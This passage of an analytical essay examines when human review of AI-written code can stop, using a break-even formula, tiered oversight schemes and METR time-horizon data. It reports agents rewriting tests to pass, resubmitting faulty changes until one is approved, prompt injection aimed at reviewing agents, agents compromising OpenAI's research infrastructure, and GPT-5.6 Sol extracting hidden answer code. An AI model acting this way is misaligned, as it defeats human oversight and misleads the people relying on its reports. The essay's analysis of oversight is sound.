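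His paper contains no new experiment, and much of its evidence is older than current agents. The studies of AI review it relies on most date from 2022 and 2023. He also cites high scores on SWE-bench, but those measure whether agents can fix bugs, and the benchmark has the flaws OpenAI found. To argue that human review is weak, he relies heavily on the 2013 and 2015 Microsoft studies of review comments, which don't provide a value for *h*.

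Newer evidence supports part of his first claim better than his own sources do. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the best agent found nearly two thirds of the bugs that had escaped the projects' own review. Agents in the study were better than people at catching severe bugs, but people were better at catching maintainability problems and had caught about 36% of the bugs that the best agent missed. Agents may therefore find more defects than human reviewers but still miss some that people catch.

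Monperrus also calls agent reviews "instantaneous" and "deterministic", meaning that the same change always gets the same result. In the benchmark, the best agent took about ten minutes, and its behaviour could vary from run to run. If reviews vary, an agent may be able to get a faulty change approved by resubmitting it. Suppose a reviewing agent catches a certain defect in 70% of runs, and the runs are independent. An agent that submits the faulty change three times has a 66% chance of getting at least one approval. A team can prevent this by keeping the first rejection in force until the code changes or someone overrules it.

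Silent approvals roughly tripled at the company that tripled its output, which supports his second claim. But "no real assurance" would mean an *h* close to zero, and nobody has measured *h* there. The speed difference shows that people can't carefully read everything agents could write. That isn't a reason to read nothing, because a company can limit how many changes its agents submit or choose which ones people read.

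He acknowledges that writing and reviewing agents from the same model family may have the same blind spots, and suggests requiring several different agents to agree. The results from pairing different models have been mixed, so it is unclear how much that would help. He also accepts that an attacker could hide instructions in a change to influence the reviewing agent, and that no complete defence exists.

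Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code that a named person must answer for. He would also involve them when an agent reports that it is uncertain. This safeguard works only if the agent recognises its uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7 did not report any when it passed 12 vulnerable changes at Airbnb without opening a file.

His conclusion adds another exception, for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. It could cover much ordinary business software. More than three quarters of the bugs in the large company's private code were not visible in the change itself. An agent could have found some by reading other files or running the program, but finding others required domain knowledge. If the night workers' overtime terms exist only in a paper contract and the payroll manager's memory, even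 a routine edit to the overtime calculation falls within Monperrus's exception until somebody writes those terms down for the agent.

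## Deciding which changes a person must read

Even Monperrus would have people approve high-risk changes, so a team that accepts his argument still has to decide which changes those are. Without a rule, the unread changes are the ones that reviewers had no time for. Osmani (2026), a software engineer who writes about coding with AI, cites data in *Agentic Code Review* from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. In that data, merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used AI more heavily. Osmani points out that nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

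### The break-even loss

Once a team has rough values for the error rate *p*, the automated detection rate *a* and the human detection rate *h*, it can use the earlier formula to sort individual changes. A reading that costs *R* pays when the loss from an escaped defect, *D*, is greater than the break-even loss:

*R* / (*p* × (1 − *a*) × *h*)

Suppose *p* is 5%, *a* is 80% and *h* is 30%, and reading a change takes half an hour and costs $50. Of every 1,000 changes, 50 contain a serious defect. Automated checks stop 40 of those, and a reader would catch 3 of the remaining 10. Reading all 1,000 changes costs $50,000, or about $16,700 for each defect caught, so reading pays if an escaped defect would cost more than that. A wrong holiday balance on a payslip might cost $500 in phone calls, far too little to justify reading. The overtime fault that went unnoticed for two years cost $720,000,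 more than 40 times the break-even loss.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. All the ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Original value | Range | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *p* | 5% | 10% down to 1% | $8,300 up to $83,000 |
| Automated detection rate, *a* | 80% | 50% up to 95% | $6,700 up to $67,000 |
| Human detection rate, *h* | 30% | 60% down to 5% | $8,300 up to $100,000 |
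| Cost of reading, *R* | $50 | $10 up to $200 | $3,300 up to $67,000 |

Each of these inputs moves the break-even loss by a factor of 10 to 20. The actual loss from a defect varies much more, from a few dollars for a crooked heading to millions for leaked bank details, so it matters most when a team compares changes. It is also the easiest to estimate, because someone who knows what the code does can judge it roughly without planting any defects.

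Errors in the other inputs can add up, though. The break-even loss is about $330 if all four are at the end of their range that favours reading, and $8 million if all four are at the other end. A team that has measured nothing can still decide whether a person must read a change that could cause a loss of $50 or $50 million, but it needs measurements if the loss could be $100,000.

Raising the automated detection rate from 80% to 81% increases the break-even loss by only 5%, but raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the break-even loss because it halves the number of defects left to find. A team with very good checks therefore needs a precise estimate of their detection rate, and 40 planted defects are too few to distinguish 98% from 99%.

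Reviewers may also not have time to read every change that the rule selects. If 30 changes qualify and reviewers can read only ten, they should start with those where review saves the most money per hour. Reading a change to the bank-details page might save $600 but take three hours, while reading a new overtime rule might save $300 in half an hour, so the overtime rule should come first.

### Where averages mislead

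Average loss is a sensible basis for deciding which changes a person must read if a company makes thousands of changes and can absorb any one failure. A 1% chance of losing $5 million has the same average loss as a certain loss of $50,000, but only the first could bankrupt a company with $1 million in the bank. Deaths and leaked secrets are also hard to value in dollars, which is one reason aviation rules instead set a maximum frequency for each class of failure.

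Reading is a weak defence against losses this large. With the original values, 1 change in 100 still has a serious defect after the automated checks, and a human reader reduces that only to 0.7 in 100. If the defect could delete the only copy of the pay records, the company should first make a backup and test that the backup can be restored. The defect would then cause a delay instead of a permanent loss. A person can still read the code too.

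The break-even rule can also fail when one defect is repeated across many programs. Suppose an agent copies the same mistaken midnight rule into 40 programs, and each copy would cost $5,000. Each loss is below the break-even loss, so nobody reads any of the changes, but together they cost $200,000. A reader who spots the mistake in one program can warn the owners of the other 39, so the team should treat the 40 edits as one change.

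Shared components carry the same risk even when nothing is copied. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) discusses the October 2025 disruption of DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon runs for other companies. A timing fault in the software that automatically manages network addresses erased the service's address for a whole region, and the disruption spread to other services in Amazon's cloud. Hall notes that the published cause was this fault, not AI-written code. Anyone estimating *D* for a change to such software would have to count everything that relies on it.

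Deliberate faults are a different problem, because *p* and *h* describe accidents. An attacker who can influence an agent will choose a fault that the checks miss and put it where nobody reads. If the team never reads changes to the payslip's appearance, an attacker can hide code in them that copies bank details. The team can reduce this risk by automatically removing the "cosmetic" label from any change that edits anything other than the style files. The team should also read a random sample of low-risk changes, so that an attacker can't count on any category going unread.

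Finally, the formula leaves out what a person learns by reading a change. Code Simplicity's *Does code quality even matter anymore?* distinguishes the risk that a change is faulty from the risk that it makes future changes more likely to be faulty, and *p* covers only the first risk. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Twelve were concerned about understanding their codebase less well, and 13 about subtle bugs passing review.

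A little learning could change the decision. Suppose a defect in the code that imports shifts would cost $10,000. Reading a change to that code prevents $30 of loss on average and costs $50. But if the reader then writes slightly better requests, and *p* falls from 5% to 4.9% for the next 100 changes to that code, she prevents another $200 of loss. These numbers are invented, and few teams could measure such a small effect, but it is still a reason to read an occasional change in every part of the system that somebody will have to maintain.

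### A procedure for each change

1. *Apply the legal minimums.* If a law, a contract or the project's own policy requires a particular check, carry it out whatever the formula gives.
2. *Sort the change by consequence and reversibility.* Work out what the worst plausible defect would cost, whom it would hurt, how soon anyone would notice and whether anyone could undo it.
3. *Choose what the person checks.* This can be the plan, the code, the running result or the release.
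4. *Name an owner.* One person decides whether the change ships and answers for it.
5. *Escalate when a check is uncertain.* Send the change to someone with the knowledge to settle the doubt, and don't merge it in the meantime.

For the payroll program, the second and third steps might give these results.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small loss** | A new payslip font: automated checks, with a person reading a random sample | A script that deletes one site's old duplicate shifts: a person checks the plan and the backup |
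| **Large loss** | A new overtime rule: the payroll manager checks the plan and some example payslips, and a programmer reads the code | A change to who can see bank details: someone with security knowledge reads the code and approves the release |

A team can often make a change less risky instead of reading it more closely. The overtime fault cost the 500 night workers $30,000 even when they noticed it on the first payslip. If the company first releases the new rule at a site with 20 of them, and somebody checks their payslips before it is released more widely, the loss is $1,200, well below the break-even loss.

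The reviewer should read the plan or the code, depending on where the likely mistake would be visible. A payroll manager can see in five minutes that a plan restarts the overtime count at midnight, but she couldn't find the same mistake in the code. A security flaw in a bank-details page may be visible only in the code.

Some developers have moved almost all their effort to planning. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, ships about 40 changes a day and has largely stopped reviewing the code. Chen writes detailed plans for 20 to 30 agents, and an automated gate checks their work before it merges, so at least one person has thought about what each change should do. But as Osmani notes, Chen has no large team and no decade-old system to look after, so a company with many users shouldn't assume his method would work for it.

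The fourth step needs an explicit rule, because engineers disagree about whether the requester or the approver is responsible for a change. Osmani's rule is that whoever merges a change is responsible for it, since nobody can call a model at night when something breaks. Google requires approval from a colleague, an owner of that part of the codebase and someone qualified in the programming language's conventions. One person often fills all three roles, according to Abseil, a site run by Google engineers that describes the process. A company could add a fourth approval, from a domain expert, for code that calculates pay.

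The fifth step can't depend on the agent reporting its own doubts, since an agent may be confident and wrong. Better triggers are events that other software can detect, such as two AI reviewers disagreeing or an edit to a file that isn't in the plan. Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code, because an agent may break a feature and then rewrite the test to expect the broken behaviour.

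### Graded oversight for regulated code

Kang has published a more formal version of this kind of sorting for banks and other regulated companies. It classifies each task by four properties: whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether anyone can undo the change without harming them, and how sensitive the data is.

In the top tier, a person approves the approach before the agent writes anything and later approves the release. In the middle tier, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release. In the bottom tier, the change goes live automatically and the company monitors it. At Kang's imaginary bank, a new threshold for approving loans goes in the top tier, a redesigned transfer screen in the middle, and an extra field in an internal log in the bottom.

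Two of Kang's principles are worth copying. Uncertainty should move a task up a tier, and the agent that wrote the code shouldn't be able to approve its release. But his decision rule doesn't fully follow the first principle. The rule applies the first condition that matches in a list, and the condition for code that directly affects customers comes before the one for uncertain classification. A customer-facing task that isn't known to be a regulated function therefore goes in the middle tier, however uncertain its classification is.

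The order of the conditions causes another anomaly. An internal task one step away from a regulated function goes in the top tier, but a task that is just as close and directly affects customers goes only in the middle tier, even though it is riskier.

The rule can also leave out people who aren't customers. Reversibility and personal data count only when code affects customers indirectly, so an internal script that permanently deletes employees' pay records could land in the bottom tier. A company could fix these problems by checking earlier for uncertainty and for links to regulated functions, and by considering everyone the code could hurt.

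Kang estimates that the scheme would preserve 84% to 97% of the agents' speed, but this figure comes from a model, not from a company that tried the scheme. The scheme also requires little evidence before relaxing oversight. A kind of task can move down a tier after 20 consecutive clean releases if people rejected fewer than 5% of the changes, monitoring found nothing unusual and the compliance staff agree. Twenty clean releases rule out only failure rates above about 14%, by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule.

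### Autonomy that adjusts to the developer

Kang's tiers depend on the task, whereas Shukla and colleagues' coding agent, Hedwig, also adapts to the developer. The program around the AI model enforces some fixed limits, such as never editing a certain folder, regardless of the model's output. For everything else, a statistical model scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the edit, how much it could affect and how often the developer approved similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig goes ahead, goes ahead and adds a line to a summary, or stops to ask. It asks less often about edits to a minor file after five approvals, and more often about edits to an important file after three refusals.

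The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks involving 11 edits. They simulated a cautious developer, and another AI model judged that four of the edits needed that developer's approval. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, stopped for only two of the four. It let through two changes to how other code calls a function, even though the instructions had told it to raise such changes. For a simulated permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still stopped four times and Claude Code never did.

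The two missed edits show why an important rule should be enforced by software that can block the action, not only by the model's instructions. Eleven edits and an imaginary developer are too little evidence to establish which tool is safer.

A more serious weakness of learning from approvals is that a developer may approve actions because she has stopped reading. Hedwig would still treat her repeated approval as a sign that similar actions are acceptable. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less as they went on. A tool that learned from those reviewers could permanently relax oversight because their attention had faded. It would be safer to relax oversight only when planted defects or a later audit show that the approvals were right.

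### Osmani's case against reading every line

In June 2026, Osmani proposed three criteria for how much review a change needs: its "blast radius" (what happens when it breaks), how long the code will stay in use, and how many people need to understand it. The blast radius corresponds to *D*. The other two cover most of what the formula leaves out, since a team gains little from understanding code that it will delete next week. He would also sort changes by risk, regardless of whether a person or an agent wrote them.

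By September he was arguing against a more radical position. In *What I believe about the future of software development*, Ball (2026) wrote that code review is already dead and that people won't find bugs in a model's code in any reasonable time. In the formula, Ball expects *h* to fall to almost zero, and then no loss would be large enough to justify reading. His main example is 900 lines of code that a model wrote for a small device, which compiled and ran perfectly the first time. One such success is little evidence about large systems. In the Microsoft-led benchmark, people caught about a third of the bugs that the best agent missed.

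Ball also predicts that most bugs will come from asking for the wrong thing. If he is right, that strengthens the case for having someone who knows payroll check the plan and the result, even if nobody reads the code.

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) agrees that line-by-line reading is ending for much code, and has dropped his own earlier advice to read every generated line. But he thinks every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. Companies could trust older code generators because those tools gave the same output every time. An AI model may not, so trust has to come from the checks around it. Osmani expects each industry to stop reading most of its code, at a speed that depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo failures that the checks miss.

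These costs explain why a web company can move sooner than an aircraft maker even if both use the same agent. But Osmani sets no threshold for either cost, so we can't use them to tell whether a particular company has moved too soon. He acknowledges that he helps build a coding tool and isn't neutral, but his argument is harder to dismiss because he still thinks someone must be responsible.

### How AI companies review their own code

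Osmani, writing from inside Anthropic, reports that the company's automated reviewer reads nearly every change, but a person still approves each merge and decides how closely to look. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54% since the company introduced the reviewer. Engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect, which suggests few false alarms, although they may ignore wrong findings without marking them. This figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

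A more useful figure comes from the company's analysis of past incidents on its claude.ai website. Automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached users. If an AI reviewer caught a third of the defects that got past a team's other automated checks, *a* in the original example would rise from 80% to about 87%, and the break-even loss would rise from $16,700 to $25,000. Some changes would no longer need a person to read them, but many still would.

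Only 16% of changes received substantive comments before the automated reviewer arrived, so many of those bugs may have got past people who had barely looked. This casts doubt on Osmani's inference that most of the bugs had got past careful people.

Leaving the depth of review to each approver is flexible, but a busy approver has a reason to decide that a change looks safe.

Meta, which also develops AI models, has a more explicit system called RADAR, which reviews low-risk changes automatically (*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026). Edits that a fixed script applies across the codebase can skip individual AI review, but an AI system must evaluate each codebase-wide edit that AI generates. This departs from Osmani's advice to ignore who wrote a change, but it makes sense because a fixed script follows the same rule every time, so checking the script covers much of the risk, while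 an AI model may handle the next file differently.

RADAR applies its strictest conditions to one group of automatically generated changes, those made by runbooks, which are sets of instructions for recurring jobs. Over 60 days, a runbook must have few reverts, few rejections by people and enough merged changes to judge it by. Each runbook also has its own limit on a risk score. RADAR excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that changes to the testing system still get human oversight. The purpose is sound, but the filter will miss a runbook that changes the testing system and has none of those words in its name.

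### Amazon's return to human sign-off

Amazon reportedly tightened human approval in March 2026, but the company disputes much of the coverage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and the second left this out. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the newspaper's report that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes.

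Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

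NDTV, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents, separately reports a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 Amazon systems that can directly affect customers. Two people must review each change, and engineers must use a tool that documents and approves it. This can be consistent with Amazon's denial, because the reset applies to these systems whether or not an AI tool helped with the change. If the report is accurate, Amazon did add human sign-off after failures, but that isn't evidence that AI-written code caused them.

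Two reviewers can make sense for systems like these. In the original example, if the second reviewer independently catches 30% of what the first one misses, the second review is worth its cost when the potential loss exceeds about $23,800. NDTV reports that an outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders.

However, the documents attribute that outage to a change that someone released without formal approval. Adding a second reviewer can't stop a change that skips review, so blocking unapproved releases would probably have helped more. Amazon says that in the AI-related incident, its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. Limiting that spread is another remedy, and it lowers *D* for every change, including those that reviewers approve by mistake.

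Amazon's cloud business had a similar dispute over an outage of Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon denied that AI was to blame but introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", according to The Stack, a technology news site. This kind of review controls what a person or agent can do to the live system, which reading a finished change can't do. But Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

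### When the sorting goes wrong

Sorting changes to save reading time is worthwhile only if the sorter rarely leaves a dangerous change unread. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 100 are dangerous because a defect in any one of them would cost $1 million. Leaving the other 900 unread saves $45,000. If the sorter also leaves 10% of the dangerous changes unread, the team loses the $30,000 that reading those ten would have saved on average, which is two-thirds of the benefit.

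Kang admits that his scheme can misclassify a task if the information about it is wrong but looks certain. Escalating doubtful cases won't catch these mistakes, because they don't look doubtful. A team can look for them by taking a random 5% of the unread changes each month and asking someone who knows the system whether each one should have been read. If ten changes a month are wrongly left unread, the team has about a 40% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 79% chance within three months. Judging whether a change should have been read takes less time than reading it for defects, so the team may be able to check a larger sample.

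Small changes are especially easy to assign to the wrong level of review. A one-character edit can move the start of the overtime day for every worker, while a 2,000-line change might only add translations of the help pages. A configuration change, which adjusts a program's settings, can switch off a login check or direct payments to the wrong bank account. Osmani suggests that configuration changes need only an automatic style check and a glance, but by his own blast-radius criterion, changes like these need the full review.

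The sorter should select changes for human review based on what the changed code can affect, including other programs that use its output. Osmani cites a study of 33,707 agent-written changes that used signals such as file type and size to predict which ones would need the most reviewing effort. Such predictions can help a team plan its week, but they aren't enough to decide what a person must read, because a dangerous change to a setting may take only ten seconds to review.

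The right category can also change while the code stays the same. A script that counts overtime shifts for a meeting is low-risk until somebody uses its totals for payroll. Osmani calls the stage when a project first gains users "the dangerous middle", because teams often keep the habits they had when nobody depended on the software. The owner should reconsider the category whenever the code gains new users, data or permissions.

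## Judging when human review can stop

A team can stop reading one kind of change long before another. A payslip font may need no reader today, while a change to who can see bank details may need one for many years. So the question of how long human review must last has to begin with conditions, and a date follows only once somebody puts numbers on them. For any one kind of change, a team can stop when all of these hold:

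- No law, contract or project policy requires a person to read it.
- A reader prevents less harm on average than the reading costs, and no single escaped defect could kill someone or ruin the company.
- The evidence for this comes from the team's own recent changes of that kind, written by the agent it uses now.
- The team would notice if the agent or the checks got worse, and it still has people who could start reading again.

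### The error rate at which reading stops paying

By the review rule, reading pays as long as *p*(1 − *a*)*hD* is greater than *R*. Solving for *p* gives the error rate at which it stops paying:

break-even *p* = *R* / ((1 − *a*) × *h* × *D*)

The earlier example assumes that automated checks catch 80% of serious defects, a reader catches 30% of the rest, and a reading costs $50. If an escaped defect costs $100,000, the break-even error rate is 0.83%, or about one change in 120. If it costs $1 million, the break-even rate is one in 1,200. The agent starts with an error rate of 5%, which is above both.

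Turning this into a date requires a guess about how fast *p* falls. Suppose it halves every six months and nothing else changes. The number of months until reading stops paying is then

6 × log₂(5% / break-even *p*)

For the $100,000 loss, 5% is six times the break-even rate, so the rate has to halve about 2.6 times to break even, which takes about 16 months. For the $1 million loss, 5% is 60 times the break-even rate, and reaching break-even takes about 35 months. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds 3.3 halvings, or 20 months.

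| Loss from an escaped defect | Break-even *p* | Months if *p* halves every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 8.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 0.83% | 10 | 16 | 31 |
| $1 million | 0.083% | 24 | 35 | 71 |
| $10 million | 0.0083% | 37 | 55 | 111 |

The six-month halving time is an assumption, and the answer scales with it. Published error rates don't supply a better figure, and the evidence is mixed. On one benchmark, the share of leading agents' attempts that worked but were insecure fell only from about 45% to about 40% between the 2025 and 2026 tests. At that pace it would take years to halve. In the study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, the share of bugs that the best review agent missed fell faster, from 52.3% to 28.1% in five months, but that figure concerns *a*, not the quality of the code.

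Mistakes in the other inputs matter less. If one of them is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one halving time, so a team whose agent actually starts at 10% would review code for 22 months instead of 16.

The other inputs can also change. If the share of defects that automated checks miss halves every year while *p* halves every six months, the surviving defects halve every four months and the 16 months become 10. If the checks don't improve and the company gives its agents higher-stakes work, so that *D* doubles every year, the 16 months become 31.

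A fall in *h* also brings the date forward, but only because reading is worth less when it catches fewer defects. With *h* at 5%, under the formula, the team could stop reading today even where a serious defect would cost $100,000. Yet one merged change in 100 would still contain a serious defect, at an average cost of $1,000 per change. The team would need better readers or better checks before it merges more of this code.

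Even with a good reader, the break-even point isn't a safe level of risk. At 0.83%, a team that merges 800 unread changes a month would release about 1.3 serious defects a month. Reading them all would reduce that to 0.9. If neither number is acceptable, the team would need a better design, better tests or fewer changes.

### What a trial withdrawal has to show

Before a team permanently stops reviewing AI-written code, it can let one kind of change merge without review for a while and have an auditor examine some of those changes later. Software should pick the sample at random, since people tend to pick changes that look easy.

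Suppose the auditor examines 300 randomly chosen merged changes and finds no serious defect. If she never misses one, the 3/*n* rule puts the share of defective changes below 1%. But if she catches only 30% of serious defects, the 1% limit applies to the defects she would have found. The true share could be as high as

1% / 0.3 = 3.3%

This is the share of changes that are still defective after the automated checks, *p*(1 − *a*). In the example, it is already 1% before the agent improves. An auditor who catches 30% of these defects would find none in 300 changes about 41% of the time. A manager could therefore withdraw the reviewers because of a clean audit that provided almost no evidence.

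If one escaped defect costs $100,000, the team can justify stopping review only by showing that fewer than 0.167% of merged changes are defective. An auditor who catches every defect would have to find none in 1,800 consecutive changes, and one who catches 30% would have to find none in 6,000. At $50 each, auditing 6,000 changes costs $300,000, or three times the loss from one escaped defect. That ratio holds for any loss when the auditor is as good as the ordinary reviewers. If an escaped defect costs $1 million, the team would need 60,000 consecutive changes with no defects found, and the audit would cost $3 million.

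Few teams would pay for that separately. They can collect the same evidence while they still review every change, because each change in which the reviewer finds no serious defect counts towards the total. A team that reviews 800 changes of one kind a month would reach 6,000 in seven and a half months.

The evidence also arrives later than the break-even date. An agent exactly at the break-even rate would get through the 6,000 readings cleanly only 5% of the time. To have an even chance, its rate must be about four times lower, which takes another two halvings, or about a year if the rate halves every six months as assumed. A team that waits for this evidence would therefore stop reading after about 28 months instead of 16.

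A clean sample of 300 is enough for low-risk changes, where an escaped defect costs $5,000 or less, even if the auditor catches only 30% of defects. A team that can reduce the loss to that level, for example by releasing each change to a few users first, may save more time by doing so than by waiting for a better agent.

Comparing incidents between read and unread changes needs far more data, although it looks like a simpler test. If reading reduces the share of defective changes from 1% to 0.7%, the team would need about 15,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

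### New models, and what should bring review back

An audit describes one agent, meaning a particular model with particular instructions and tools. When any of these change, the audit no longer describes the agent writing the pull requests. A new model will probably be better on average, but the team needs to know how it performs on the kind of code changes the team makes. A good run of past upgrades doesn't settle this. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, even if all ten previous upgrades were improvements, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't be.

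Models change faster than most teams can gather the evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks new models, added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By May it listed Opus 4.7 among recent models not yet measured. A team that upgraded each time and needed seven and a half months of clean changes from each model would not have finished gathering evidence on any of the three.

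If a team started from zero with every upgrade, review would never end, so it has to compromise. It can stay on one version for longer, if the supplier keeps that version available. It can test the new model on old requests whose correct results are known. It can also resume review for the first 300 changes after an upgrade, which is too few to prove a rate as low as 0.167% but enough to detect a much higher one. If the new model left serious defects in 5% of merged changes, a reviewer who catches 30% of them would find at least one about 99% of the time.

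Apart from a new model, several events should bring readers back:

- *A serious defect turns up.* At the break-even rate for a $100,000 loss, an auditor who catches 30% would find one in a sample of 100 only about 5% of the time. One is therefore enough to resume reading while the team looks for others.
- *A check goes quiet.* Ferris and Bonilla suggest asking whether there is evidence that each check ran, whether missing results stay visible, and whether the check observes the intended outcome or a convenient substitute.
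- *The agent games a check.* If it rewrites a test to get a pass, its other passes are in doubt as well.
- *The stakes rise.* If the owner moves the code into a riskier category, the trial no longer covers it.

The team should write these triggers down before the trial, while nobody yet depends on the extra speed. It also has to keep some reviewers in practice, since people who haven't read the code for two years may be unable to resume reviewing it.

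Restricting one AI model can shift work to others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company put extra restrictions on its Astra model in August, after finding in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the drop. Developers with a deadline might similarly switch agents if review returned for one and not for another. A trigger for restoring review should therefore apply to every agent that makes the same kind of change.

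### Time horizons and high reliability

People who want to predict when human review can stop often turn to METR's time horizons, because they show steady progress over several years. METR times skilled people on self-contained software tasks, runs each AI agent on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months.

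A payroll company needs to know about 99%, or more. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one to the other. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks. In general, if *T* is the 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

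0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Setting this to 99% gives

*t* = *T* × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ *T* / 69

So a 12-hour horizon at 50% implies a horizon of about 10 minutes at 99%. For the agent to complete 12-hour tasks 99% of the time, its horizon has to grow 69-fold. That is about six doublings, which would take about two years at four months each, or more than three and a half years at seven months each. The slower pace could return, because *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing.

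Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and the whole task fails if any of them fails. The earlier formula for *p* uses the same idea, with each decision having the same chance of going wrong.

The 80% horizon can be used to test whether the chance of failure is constant. If it is, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or 25% of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and the difference from 32% could be noise. The gap is much wider for Opus 4.6. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 3 hours and 50 minutes, but METR's March figures imply about 1 hour and 10 minutes. Errors in the estimated task lengths explain some of this gap, since they tend to push the 80% figure down and the 50% figure up. In four different fits that adjust for these errors, METR's 80% horizon was still only 17% to 20% of the 50% horizon.

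Ord has since dropped his assumption that the failure rate is constant. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the rate change during a task, and found that, for every model, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), and pointed out that agents therefore do better on very long tasks than he had thought but worse on short ones, which is where the 99% horizon lies.

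Hamilton's curve replaces *t*/*T* in Ord's formula with (*t*/*T*)ˢ. When *s* is 1, the failure rate is constant. *s* is typically about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for the people in METR's data. If *s* is 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of only about 37 seconds at 99%. Raising the 99% horizon to 12 hours would take about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years at four months each.

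The 37-second figure is too uncertain to plan around. Hamilton found that METR's own curve fits the data about as well as his, and Ord notes that the two curves give 99% horizons that differ 20-fold. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR has about 230.

The two curves allow a rough check on the six-month halving time. If the failure rate is constant, doubling the horizon halves the failures on short tasks, so *p* would halve every four months. If *s* is 0.6, each doubling removes only about a third of those failures, so *p* would take nearly seven months to halve. Six months falls between these two figures. But the check is valid only if serious defects become rarer at the same pace as failed benchmark tasks, and the defects that matter most are those that automatic marking doesn't catch.

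METR itself warns against most of these uses. In another note from January, METR (2026) explains that people can't necessarily delegate tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, since some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The horizon also depends on the kind of work, and was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer than for software tasks.

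Agents can also cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 11 hours when counting cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when discarding them, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes, but considers none of these figures robust. For a team that wants to replace human reviewers with tests, the cheating matters more than the horizon, because an agent that looks for the answers in METR's tests may do the same in the team's own.

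In METR's tracker, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate doesn't mean that each task has a 50% chance of success. This detail is more useful to a team than the curves, because its agent may get one kind of request right every time. The team can then stop reviewing those requests first, long before the average horizon would suggest.

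### Forecasts with dates

Some of the boldest forecasts are about when developers will stop reading code, which may happen well before it is safe to stop. In *Nobody is going to read the code*, Loker (2026) predicted on 12 May 2026 that within 12 months most developers would not look at code at all. His article appeared on the website of CodeRabbit, which sells automated review. He thinks AI tools still make more mistakes than people, and cites the company's analysis of 470 pull requests, in which logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI-written ones. He expects human review to end because people can't keep up, and automated review to take over.

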